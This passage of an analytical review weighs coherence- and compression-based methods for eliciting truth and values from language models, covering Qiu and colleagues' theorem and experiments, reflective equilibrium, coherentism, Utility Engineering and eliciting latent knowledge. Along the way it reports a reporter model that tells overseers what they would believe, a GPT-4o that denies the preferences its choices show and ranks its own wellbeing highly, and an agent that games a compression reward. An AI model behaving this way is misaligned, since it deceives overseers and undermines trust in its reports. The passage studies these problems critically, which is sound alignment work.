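Theorem 5.5, the main theoretical result of Qiu and colleagues, concerns the choice of prior. A learner has some labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and looks for answers that fit the labels, with a penalty for long descriptions. The theorem gives a lower bound on the learner's accuracy that holds with a chosen probability. This bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the process that produced the data. Qiu and colleagues argue that the closest available prior for language is a pretrained model, because it has learned from the largest sample.

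A simpler bound in the same paper shows how much the choice of prior can matter. Suppose the right answers to a very large set of questions take 50 bits to describe under one prior and 500 bits under another. With 10,000 labels, the learner has a 95% chance of reaching an accuracy of at least 85% with the better prior and at least 55% with the worse one. With 1,000 labels, the guaranteed accuracy falls to 54% with the better prior, and the bound for the worse one falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

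Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the theorem's limits. A high lower bound is not the same as high accuracy, and a method that is best in the worst case may be less accurate than others in ordinary cases. They haven't compared coherence with other penalties experimentally. The theorem also requires the accepted chance of failure, δ, to be so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. If the answers take 50 bits, δ has to be far below 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Few developers would choose a training method based on its performance in such rare cases.

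The theorem also assumes that the learner has labels, whereas a method such as ICM maximises a form of coherence without any. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone is equivalent to fitting labels with a penalty, provided that the number of unlabelled questions is right. They reason that a pretrained model has already learned from its training text, so answers that are coherent under its prior should also fit that text. This argument relies on two approximations that they do not prove. They also warn that on a narrow subject the questions can easily outnumber the relevant examples in the training text, and that the loss of accuracy could then be arbitrarily large.

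They expect coherence to lead to the truth if the true set of answers has a shorter description than an average set drawn from the prior. This condition looks too weak, because a search for the most coherent set returns the one with the shortest description. For example, if the true set takes 1.5 bits to describe, a false set takes 1.3, and the average is 2.7, the condition holds but the search returns the false set.

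### The GSM8K experiment

Qiu and colleagues tested coherence optimisation on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In each run, the model first answered 100 problems. Then, in each of 40 rounds, the procedure put a random quarter of the current answers into the prompt as examples, and the model answered the remaining problems again. Across 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%.

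The paper also gives a peak of 45.9%, which is the average of each run's best round. That round came at different times in different runs. Accuracy on 100 problems can vary by several points by chance, so the best of 40 rounds will usually be well above the typical one. A developer without an answer key could not identify the best round and should expect accuracy nearer 35.6%.

The results are more convincing on 200 problems that were not part of the search, where accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model on GSM8K under its own test conditions, so the model could probably already solve many of these problems, and the gain looks like elicitation.

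Keeping more of the old answers in each round worked less well, and accuracy ended at only 27.7% when the procedure kept 85% of them. In theory this version should have done better, because it is closest to exact Gibbs sampling. But over 40 rounds it answers each problem again only about six times, compared with 30 times when it keeps 25%, so the search may not have got as far.

In early runs, the examples in the prompt came only from the latest answers, and the model sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of responses. Qiu and colleagues suspect that these responses were coherent but wrong. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt, which kept the search closer to where it had started.

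### Base, chat and reasoning models as priors

Several kinds of model can supply the prior. Qiu and colleagues compared three from the Qwen3 family, namely base models, chat models trained further to be helpful and safe, and reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers. They collected answers to open-ended research questions from eight other models and calculated how many bits it took to encode the answers under each prior. They then checked whether the models whose answers took fewer bits had higher ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses.

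Small base, reasoning and chat models did about equally well as priors. As model size increased, the match between short descriptions and high ratings showed the best trend for base models, followed by reasoning models and then chat models.

Qiu and colleagues treat the ratings as a measure of truthfulness, but people may also vote for answers that are pleasant or well organised. If the ratings measure what people like, the result is rather odd, because the chat models were trained on human preferences and were still the worst guide to them. Preference training may distort a model's probabilities, or the result may be due to chance, since the comparison used only eight models.

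A developer could also choose a prior based on the values it encodes. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a model that has already had safety training, since deceptive answers would be improbable under it and so take many bits to encode. By the data-processing argument, a search for coherence could bring out only values already in this model or the questions. They also warn that a small flaw in the prior reduces accuracy only modestly but could do unlimited damage to alignment, because a strong search for coherence may exploit the flaw.

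### Errors and stereotypes that are cheap to describe

"Most compressible" always means most compressible under some prior. A prior learned from human text gives short codes to whatever people often write, including their mistakes.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training on text filters out errors. He trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, measured against every possible error. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%, so training had not filtered out the rule at all. When 60% of the solutions followed the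 false rule, the model gave the wrong solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs.

Popular misconceptions resemble the false rule more than random errors, because people tend to repeat them in the same form. But the comparison is limited, because Krestnikov's largest models had only about three billion parameters, and one false rule of a different design lost some probability to the correct solutions. He also couldn't confirm that compression explains the results, since false rules that took more information to store were not filtered out any better.

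Stereotypes can have short descriptions even when the prior is accurate. Suppose 90% of the nurses in a country are women, and a model has learned this proportion correctly. The model is given only the initials of 100 nurses and asked for the sex of each. Under its prior, answering "woman" every time takes 15 bits to encode, while the true list of 90 women and 10 men takes 47. Training the model to give the most compressible answers would therefore teach it that every nurse is a woman, although it had correctly learned that one in ten is a man.

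In reply to the general worry, Qiu and colleagues argue that most coherent falsehoods conflict with something else in the pretraining text, which makes them harder to compress. Their example is the defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. On this view, coherence optimisation works towards what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which someone's principles no longer conflict with their judgements about particular cases. But the conflict only helps if the prior contains the better principle and gives it enough weight. If nearly all of the training text had come from slaveholders, dropping the principle might have compressed the text better than condemning slavery. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the prior contains enough to single out one best set of answers.

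### Why simplicity alone cannot identify values

Human text brings human errors with it, and the usual candidate for a more neutral prior is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who prefers the simplest explanation couldn't work out what a person values, even if the observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation.

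In their framework, behaviour results from a reward, which represents what someone values, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose Maya always chooses tea over coffee. At least three descriptions fit:

| Description of Maya | Reward | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | R: tea 1, coffee 0 | Picks the highest reward | Tea |
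| Anti-rational agent | −R: tea −1, coffee 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Tea |
| Rule-follower | None: tea 0, coffee 0 | Picks tea regardless of reward | Tea |

Watching Maya for longer would not show which description is right, because each predicts the same behavior. They differ in what they imply would be good for her, so a machine that used the anti-rational description would bring her coffee.

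Simplicity doesn't help much either. The anti-rational description only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner, and a program that finds the lowest number is about as long as one that finds the highest. The rule-follower description contains little more than the behaviour itself, which any complete description must generate. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that both kinds of description are close in length to their rivals in any programming language that can express these steps briefly. This also holds for people with complicated biases.

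They argue, but do not prove, that the description most people would accept is much longer than the shortest one, because it would have to cover every human bias in detail. In one study, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description would have to specify the strength of this effect and classify it as a mistake rather than a preference. People also disagree, both within and between cultures, about what counts as rational.

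One objection to this part of the argument is that people may in fact act by pursuing what they want with limited foresight, and the shortest program for their behaviour may already contain their wants. The rule-follower description would then be slightly longer, because it would need that same program plus a little more. Similarly, a physical "law" that lists every event fits the evidence, but few physicists worry that preferring simplicity will lead them to it. However, the objection does not apply to the anti-rational description, which reverses the wants and need not be any longer.

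Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the observer also counts how long the program takes to run, the rule-follower is still about as simple as before. Requiring the reward and the planner to be equally complex rules out the extreme cases but allows mixtures of them.

Looking inside the agent is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have guessed from his confident manner that his hand is better. The two lines of reasoning use different information and have opposite aims, but an observer could tell them apart only by knowing what each part of her reasoning represents. Anyone using CCS to find truth in a model's activations faced the same difficulty.

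The observer could also ask Maya what she likes, but speaking is behaviour too. An anti-rational Maya would say she likes tea for the same perverse reason she drinks it. To take her at her word, the observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They think people must share many such assumptions, because people so often agree about what someone else wants.

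A language model could plausibly learn these assumptions from human text. People explain each other's choices by what they want, so "Maya likes tea" is far more probable there than "Maya hates tea and always does what she hates". Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could design a programming language in which the right description had the shortest possible code, but they exclude such languages as unreasonable. A pretrained prior is biased towards the right description in a similar way, because the model has learned the assumptions people make about each other.

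### How complex human values are

The entry *complexity of value* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, defines the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a few simple rules can't sum them up. It distinguishes this from the fragility of value, the thesis that losing even a small part of our values could lead to results most people would find unacceptable. For example, if a future kept every human value except novelty, people might relive a single perfect experience forever. If both theses are right, a strong preference for short descriptions is dangerous, because exceptions and secondary concerns take extra bits to describe, and a search for the shortest description would tend to drop them.

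*Complexity of value*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, states the thesis that there is no simple and "non-meta" solution to what an AI should want. A "meta" solution can be short because it refers to people's values without listing them. The phrase "helpful and harmless" in ICM's task sentence works this way for a model that has learned from human text. So human values could need a very long description under a neutral prior but a fairly short one under a pretrained prior.

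### Rewarding progress in compression

Schmidhuber proposes a different use of compression, in which an agent earns reward for finding shorter descriptions of what it has observed:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

The weather station's staff would earn 919 points for discovering how to record 1,000 desert days in 81 bits instead of 1,000. They would earn nothing for reusing that discovery or for studying fair coin tosses, which no code can shorten on average. Schmidhuber describes this reward as the steepness of the learning curve and uses it to explain curiosity, science and art. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) develop the idea into a way to predict which data will allow more progress, and analyse it under three priors.

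The reward is an incomplete guide to values because it depends on how much the agent learns, not on what it learns. An agent would get the same reward for working out how fraudsters choose their victims as for working out how nurses comfort their patients, if both discoveries saved the same number of bits. It could also build a machine that encrypts an endless row of zeros and later reveals the key. The key would suddenly make a huge stream of apparent noise easy to describe, and the agent would get an enormous reward for a useless discovery.

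## Whether coherence can justify a moral view

Many moral philosophers try to reach sound views by making their own judgements agree with each other. Critics have long asked why agreement should make any of those judgements right, and the same question applies to a training method that searches for coherent moral labels.

### Reflective equilibrium

In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of reasoning by checking them and particular inferences against each other. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to make, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. John Rawls applied this idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the end state reflective equilibrium.

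Suppose a woman thinks it is fine to tell a white lie about a present, but wrong for a doctor to give a patient false good news. She considers the principle that nobody should ever deceive anyone, which fits her view of the doctor but not of the present. She can decide that white lies are wrong too, or weaken the principle to allow lies about trivial matters. Then a friend who sings badly asks her whether to quit his job for a career in music, and she has to reconsider. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree, and no case or argument she knows of makes her want to change either.

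The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes reflective equilibrium as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Rawls started only from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also left out judgements they felt unsure about.

In a narrow equilibrium, a person finds principles that match her initial judgements and smooths out a few irregularities. Rawls preferred a wide equilibrium, in which she considers every plausible principle and the arguments for and against it, along with relevant findings from subjects such as psychology and economics. Any of her initial judgements may change. Nobody could finish this task, and Rawls admitted that he had compared his own theory with only a few rivals.

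Norman Daniels added a safeguard against circular support. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and on that basis alone decides that people are not responsible for their choices. If he then cites this as a further reason to help the badly off, he counts one conviction twice. Qiu and colleagues connect this worry with internal coherence maximization (ICM), in which two labels can support each other because each helps to predict the other.

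### The charge of tidying up prejudices

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think the moral beliefs people hold most confidently are also the most credible. Without such a reason, an equilibrium might be only a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the objection in 2010 with the example of someone who judges that killing at random is morally required. A person could make this judgement calmly, with good information and nothing to gain, so it would pass Rawls's tests.

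Peter Singer questions ordinary moral judgements. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Brain scans show more activity in areas associated with emotion when people consider cases like the footbridge. Singer suggested in 2005 that this response evolved because our ancestors could kill each other at close quarters, whereas killing by diverting a trolley became possible only recently. He thought it morally irrelevant how long a way of killing has existed, and concluded that such judgements should not have a central role in moral theory.

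Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' verdicts, and that neither reflection nor familiarity with the topic reduced the effect.

T. M. Scanlon replies that the justification comes from the process of examining and revising judgements, not from the confidence people start with. Folke Tersman adds that a wide equilibrium can include Singer's argument. Anyone who accepts it can discount the judgements that evolution has distorted.

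Some critics would instead admit only judgements that already have some justification. Knight doubts this is sensible, because evidence can be thin even for judgements that people hold firmly. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, also argue against selecting judgements in advance. On this view, deciding which judgements to trust is part of the process, and selecting them beforehand would settle that question too early.

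Singer thinks a method that can absorb every criticism is close to vacuous. Scanlon concedes much of this, but points out that the method still forbids anyone to declare one class of judgements justified before the process begins, or to exclude a class from it.

Defenders also compare the committed random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who may follow proper procedure and still reach absurd results. The comparison is fair, but defenders who make it concede most of Brandt's point. If the method works well only for people who start with mostly reasonable judgements, some of the justification has to come from those judgements.

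ICM is closer to narrow than to wide equilibrium. It adjusts labels until they fit each other under a fixed rule, and it has no step in which an argument like Singer's could discredit a whole group of them. Singer's argument may well be in the model's training data, but the search will bring the labels into line with it only if that makes them easier to predict.

### Many systems can be equally coherent

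Coherentism extends the idea behind reflective equilibrium to all beliefs. According to Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. An obvious difficulty is that many incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent, and a well-plotted novel may be more coherent than an honest diary.

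Laurence BonJour answered in 1985 that we acquire some beliefs without inferring or choosing them. For example, someone who looks out of the window may find herself believing that there is a red bus outside. BonJour called such beliefs cognitively spontaneous, and required any acceptable system of beliefs to treat a good range of them as reliable. An invented system would soon conflict with them. If a system stays coherent for years as new beliefs of this kind are added, he argued, the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world.

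The moral counterpart of perception would be an immediate reaction to a case, such as horror at seeing someone hit a child. But while buses cause beliefs about buses, Brandt and Singer suspect that upbringing and evolution cause our moral reactions, whether or not those reactions are correct. ICM lacks even reactions like these, because once a researcher has chosen the model and the examples, it receives no new input that could conflict with a coherent set of labels.

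### When agreement is evidence

In 1946, C. I. Lewis compared coherence to witnesses who independently tell the same story. He thought their agreement could make the story very probable even if each witness was fairly unreliable, but only if each had some credibility to begin with. BonJour disagreed that initial credibility was necessary and claimed that independence was enough.

Probability theory supports Lewis. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and three witnesses all say that it is true. Each is right with probability r, whether the claim is true or false. If they are independent, each report multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by r/(1 − r):

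| Witnesses | Odds after three reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, independent | 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 | 77% |
| Right 50% of the time, independent | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 50% |
| Right 40% of the time, independent | 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.30 | 23% |
| First right 60% of the time, the others copy | 1.5 | 60% |

Independence here means that once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report doesn't help us predict another's. Michael Huemer proved in 1997, and Olsson more generally in 2002, that under this condition reports with no individual value have no value together. The second row shows why, since multiplying by one any number of times changes nothing.

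Huemer later rejected his own proof because he thought it misdescribed both independence and the lack of initial credibility. He showed that under different, less standard definitions, agreement can raise the probability of a claim even without initial credibility, but not that it must. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* also distinguishes between strengthening justification and creating it. Many philosophers who are not coherentists accept that coherence can strengthen beliefs that have some other support, but coherentists need it to justify beliefs that have none.

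Lewis was right that "some credibility" can be very little. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, and a witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. One report gives a 10% chance that the named person is guilty. If a second independent witness names the same person, the chance rises to 55%, and with a third it reaches 93%. Agreement is strong evidence here because mistaken witnesses would rarely pick the same name. A yes-or-no moral question has only one wrong answer, so mistaken witnesses will always agree with each other.

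Repeated samples from one model are much more like copied testimony. Suppose a model's usual answer is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, and it gives that answer in 95% of samples. A single sample is then right 59% of the time. If three samples agree, their answer is right 60% of the time, and the figure is still 60% if a thousand agree.

The people who wrote the training text provide better evidence than the samples do, because there are many of them and they lived different lives. But they also learned their morals from parents, scriptures and each other, so ten thousand writers who condemn a practice may provide no more independent evidence than a few dozen would. Nobody knows how much to discount their agreement.

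### Two impossibility results

Even when witnesses are independent and somewhat reliable, a more coherent story may be less likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved a result of this kind in 2003, and Olsson proved another in 2005.

Both results cover any measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the statements and their combinations. One of the many that philosophers have proposed divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. Another, from Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all are true by what it would be if the statements were independent, so it is higher when the statements agree on something specific. If two witnesses both accuse John, who has a 10% prior chance of being guilty, Shogenji's measure is 10. If both say only that one of three such suspects did it, the measure is about 3.3.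 The first measure is 1 in both cases.

Qiu and colleagues' measure is the logarithm of the joint probability. Olsson rejects joint probability as a measure of agreement. Two witnesses might both accuse John, or one might say "John or James" and the other "John or Mary". The joint probability is the same in both cases, although only the first pair agree completely.

Bovens and Hartmann asked whether, all else being equal, a more coherent set of reports from independent, somewhat reliable witnesses is always at least as likely to be true. They held fixed the witnesses' reliability and the prior probability that all the statements are true. An example with invented numbers shows how their proof works. Three witnesses each report one statement. In set S, the prior probability is 10% that all three statements are true, 10% that exactly one is false, and 80% that all three are false. In set T,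 the prior probability is 10% that all three are true and 90% that exactly two are false.

| How much likelier a witness is to report a truth than a falsehood | Probability that all of S is true | Probability that all of T is true |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 95% | 98% |
| Twice | 40% | 31% |

T is more likely than S to be true when the witnesses are very reliable, but S is more likely when they are less reliable. A measure of coherence doesn't depend on reliability, so it ranks the two sets the same way in both rows and must be wrong in one of them. Calling the sets equally coherent doesn't help, because then they should be equally probable.

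Olsson considered two witnesses who report the same statement. Their reliability is uncertain, so their agreement can make them seem more trustworthy. He kept the initial probability that they are reliable fixed and varied the prior probability of the statement. He proved that if a measure of coherence changes with that prior, then more coherence sometimes goes with a lower probability of truth.

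Critics dispute what each proof holds fixed. Olsson warns that adding enough further conditions would make coherence lead to truth by definition. The proofs also allow coherence to be a useful guide most of the time. In computer simulations, Staffan Angere found that for nearly all established measures, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases. This fits ICM's good results on mathematics, where a pretrained model is right fairly often. For moral questions, a developer would need some idea of how reliable the model's moral judgements are, which coherence cannot provide.

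### Caligula and other coherent eccentrics

The argument so far has assumed that moral questions have correct answers, which a coherent set of views may or may not match. Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula raises a different problem. This imaginary emperor wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, makes no mistakes in reasoning, and has no wish that conflicts with this one. Gibbard asks what, if anything, he has got wrong.

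Sharon Street discussed such characters in 2009 as "ideally coherent eccentrics". Another example is Derek Parfit's man who cares about his own pleasure and pain in the usual way, except when they fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Street accepts that such people, if they really are coherent, have made no mistake, because on her view a person's reasons depend on the values that person starts with. Other people, given their own values, may have excellent reasons to lock Caligula up.

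Describing a coherent eccentric is harder than it looks. Street distinguishes two readings of Parfit's example, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues for a third. On one of Street's readings, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he regrets the operation he scheduled. As she points out, his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. Caligula avoids this conflict because he can want the same thing every day.

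### Whether rational agents would converge

Street and Christine Korsgaard are both constructivists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that any truths about what we ought to do depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. Street and Korsgaard disagree about whether rationality would lead everyone to morality.

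Korsgaard thinks coherence can justify a moral view. In her view, people who act for reasons must value their own capacity to choose, because their choices make their ends worth pursuing, and they cannot consistently deny the value of this capacity in others. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) calls the general approach constitutivism, the attempt to derive moral reasons from facts about what it is to be an agent. If it succeeds, Caligula is not fully coherent.

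Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that when we say someone has a reason to act, we assume that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. He took past progress through moral argument as some evidence that they would. Parfit also expected careful and well-informed people to reach similar moral beliefs under ideal conditions, but he thought they would get there by recognizing reasons that apply to everyone, rather than through coherence. For example, he thought that what agony feels like gives everyone a reason to avoid it. The man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays may be perfectly coherent, but in Parfit's view he is irrational because he fails to respond to that reason.

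If Korsgaard is right, a method that learns values from coherence alone could in principle start from Caligula's values and end in morality. But it would have to detect the contradiction she sees in his values, and ICM's rules would not. Caligula could always mark the crueller of two replies as better without breaking the rule against calling each reply better than the other. His labels would also be very easy to predict. Korsgaard's contradiction appears only at the end of a long argument, and philosophers who know that argument well still disagree about whether it works.

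If Parfit is right, a model needs to recognise moral reasons as well as be consistent. It might learn to do so from the writing of people who recognised them, but then the coherence signal relies on that writing. If Street is right, the outcome depends on the model's starting values. Training for coherence may make a model more consistently decent if its training text reflects mostly decent people, but it would also make a model that started with Caligula's values follow them more consistently. Smith's evidence gives some hope that people who argue with each other can reach agreement, but it comes from humans, who start with a great deal in common.

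### Language models with coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) looked for coherent values in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made each model choose which of two it would prefer by answering A or B. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so that a habit of picking the first option would not count as a preference.

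They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible:

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the gap between the two utilities into a probability, which is 50% when the gap is zero. If one set of utilities predicts most of a model's choices, the model's preferences are coherent in the sense that they follow a single ranking, with some noise.

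Larger models fitted this description better. The chance of finding a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% for the largest. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences were objectionable. Mazeika and colleagues compared lives in different countries by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan had about the same utility as ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But larger models were generally averse to gaining power by force.

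The ratio of ten to one means that GPT-4o preferred one Japanese life to one American life about as strongly as it preferred ten American lives to one. If the model hardly responds to the number of lives, even a slight preference between countries produces a very large exchange rate. Suppose it chose ten American lives over one only 56% of the time. Assuming equal variances, it would produce the same ratio by choosing one Japanese life over one American life 56% of the time.

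The forced choice is another weakness, because a model that regards two lives as equal cannot say so. Later in 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised survey-style measurements of models' values more broadly in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that leading models' preferences were highly unstable when the questions were presented differently. Averaging over two orders removes only one source of this instability. The low rate of cycles is therefore good evidence that a model's ranking is stable under one way of asking, but weaker evidence of values that would guide its behaviour elsewhere.

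Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar preferences, and suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. If so, the moral verdicts a developer gets from several large models are not independent evidence, because the models learned much of what they say from the same text.

Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o, when asked outright, may deny preferring one country's people to another's, which conflicts with its choices. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium would have to give up either the principle of equal worth or the choices, and most people would keep the principle. A search for coherence might instead drop the principle, which is a single general statement, and keep thousands of choices that already fit together.

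## What intrinsic signals reveal about honesty

GPT-4o may not be lying when it denies the national preferences that its choices suggest. It may have no access to whatever drives its choices, or the forced choice may have created a preference that the model doesn't otherwise have. Before calling the denial dishonest, we would need to know what the model believes. An intrinsic signal has to be based on the same outputs and activations that leave this unclear.

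### Truth, belief and assertion

Suppose a shop closes at six, and a customer asks a model when it closes.

| Model believes | Model says | Honest? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Six | Yes | Yes |
| Five | Five | Yes | No |
| Six | Five | No | No |
| Five | Six | No | Yes |

An answer key would pass a model that tried to mislead a customer but gave the right time by accident, and it would fail a model that made an honest mistake. Confidence and agreement measure only what a model tends to say, so a model that always says "five" scores the same whether it is lying or mistaken. Coherence may track the truth or just what most people believe. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) comes closest to measuring belief because it reads the model's activations instead of its words, but it finds whatever feature is most prominent in them, which may not be belief.

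Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. A thin sense of the word is enough here: a model believes something if information to that effect guides what it does. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes a behavioural test for something similar, counting knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly under at least one tested condition, such as a reworded question. This test is lenient, because a model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will answer at least one of ten rewordings correctly 99.9% of the time.

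Most experiments in this area compare a model's answers with an answer key, so they measure whether the answers are true. They tell us about honesty only where we have some reason to think the model knew the answer.

### Errors that repeated sampling can catch

A model that has no idea when an obscure composer was born may still give a year. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to catch such answers without a key. They sample several answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest form, with p(c) as the share of answers that have meaning c, the measure is

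H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Semantic entropy measures how much answers differ in meaning, so it can be zero even when every answer is false. Ten answers that give ten different birth years have a semantic entropy of 3.3 bits. The entropy is zero if all ten answers claim that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, which is false, even if each answer words the claim differently.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. Errors that a model repeats consistently are common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers on which all samples agree are wrong. In a pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model answered reading-comprehension questions ten times each, and for about 12% of its false answers, all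 ten outputs were identical. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. That should help when a model is uncertain but its answers don't vary. It would not help with a model that has thoroughly learned the chewing-gum myth, because that model is not uncertain.

Semantic entropy gives some evidence about honesty. If a model's answer changes in meaning every time it is asked a question, the model probably has no belief about the answer, and stating any one of those answers without qualification gives a false impression of knowledge. But a score of zero, which means the model gives the same answer every time, doesn't distinguish a correct answer from a sincere mistake or a well-rehearsed lie.

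Rewording the question can separate some of these cases. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rewords the question from errors that persist under any phrasing. (It calls the persistent kind "confabulation", almost the reverse of the 2024 usage.) An error that disappears suggests that the model had the right answer available and didn't give it. If the error persists, the model may lack the right answer, or it may have the right answer and consistently give a false one.

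### The reporter that says what people would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to make a model report what it knows but its overseers cannot see. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes camera footage and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People approve plans whose predicted footage looks good.

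Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor would correctly forecast footage of a diamond. To do so, it would have to represent the thief's trick somewhere in its calculations, although nothing in the footage reveals the trick.

The developers could add a reporter, which reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train it on simple scenes where people can be sure what happened. At least two very different reporters would do perfectly in that training:

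- **The direct translator** puts the predictor's information into human terms, and so says what a person should believe.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and says that.

The translator and the simulator give identical answers in simple scenes, so they have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when the thief fools the camera. The translator's answer is then that the diamond is gone, and the simulator's is that it is safe. If people make mistakes in the training labels, training favours the simulator. For example, if ten labels in a thousand are wrong, the simulator matches all thousand and the translator matches 990.

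Intrinsic signals don't obviously help to choose between honest answers and answers that simulate what a human observer would believe. A simulator that reports that the diamond is in place will also report that nobody has touched the camera and no thief has entered the room. These answers are consistent because they all describe the world as one observer pictures it. They would also stay the same under repeated sampling, and each would be easy to predict from the rest. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem in 2023, when their probes predicted the opinion of a character in the prompt.

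Other researchers have looked for a property that favours the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe the main ideas among 197 proposals and give a counterexample to each. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers change gradually as the world changes. Suppose a thief takes the diamond on each of ten attempts, raising a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The translator reports that the diamond is gone all ten times, while the simulator reports that it is gone nine times and then abruptly that it is safe, so the reward seems to favour the translator. The counterexample is a predictor that might store its knowledge as sentences. The reward has to measure changes in the world by changes in the predictor's internal state, and inserting the word "not" changes that state only slightly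 even when it describes a large change in the world. An honest reporter's answers would therefore change abruptly too.

Another idea was to compress the predictor's state to just enough information to answer people's questions, in the hope that the reporter could no longer work out what a human observer would think. But the shortest encoding might come from simulating the observer's view of the world and recording only the answers that fit it. That encoding would copy the observer's errors and save space by discarding everything people don't find meaningful. The Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone could always compute such an encoding, and expects a real compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

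These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method with no plausible counterexample, so they counted any possible failure against a method, however unlikely it was. But the human simulator is a plausible outcome for a language model, because the model learns from text in which people write "true" next to what they believe. The good results of label-free methods on common misconceptions suggest that a model can still do better than the average person, at least where somebody has written down the correction. These results are little evidence about facts that the model has worked out but no person has recorded.

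### When something stands out more than truth

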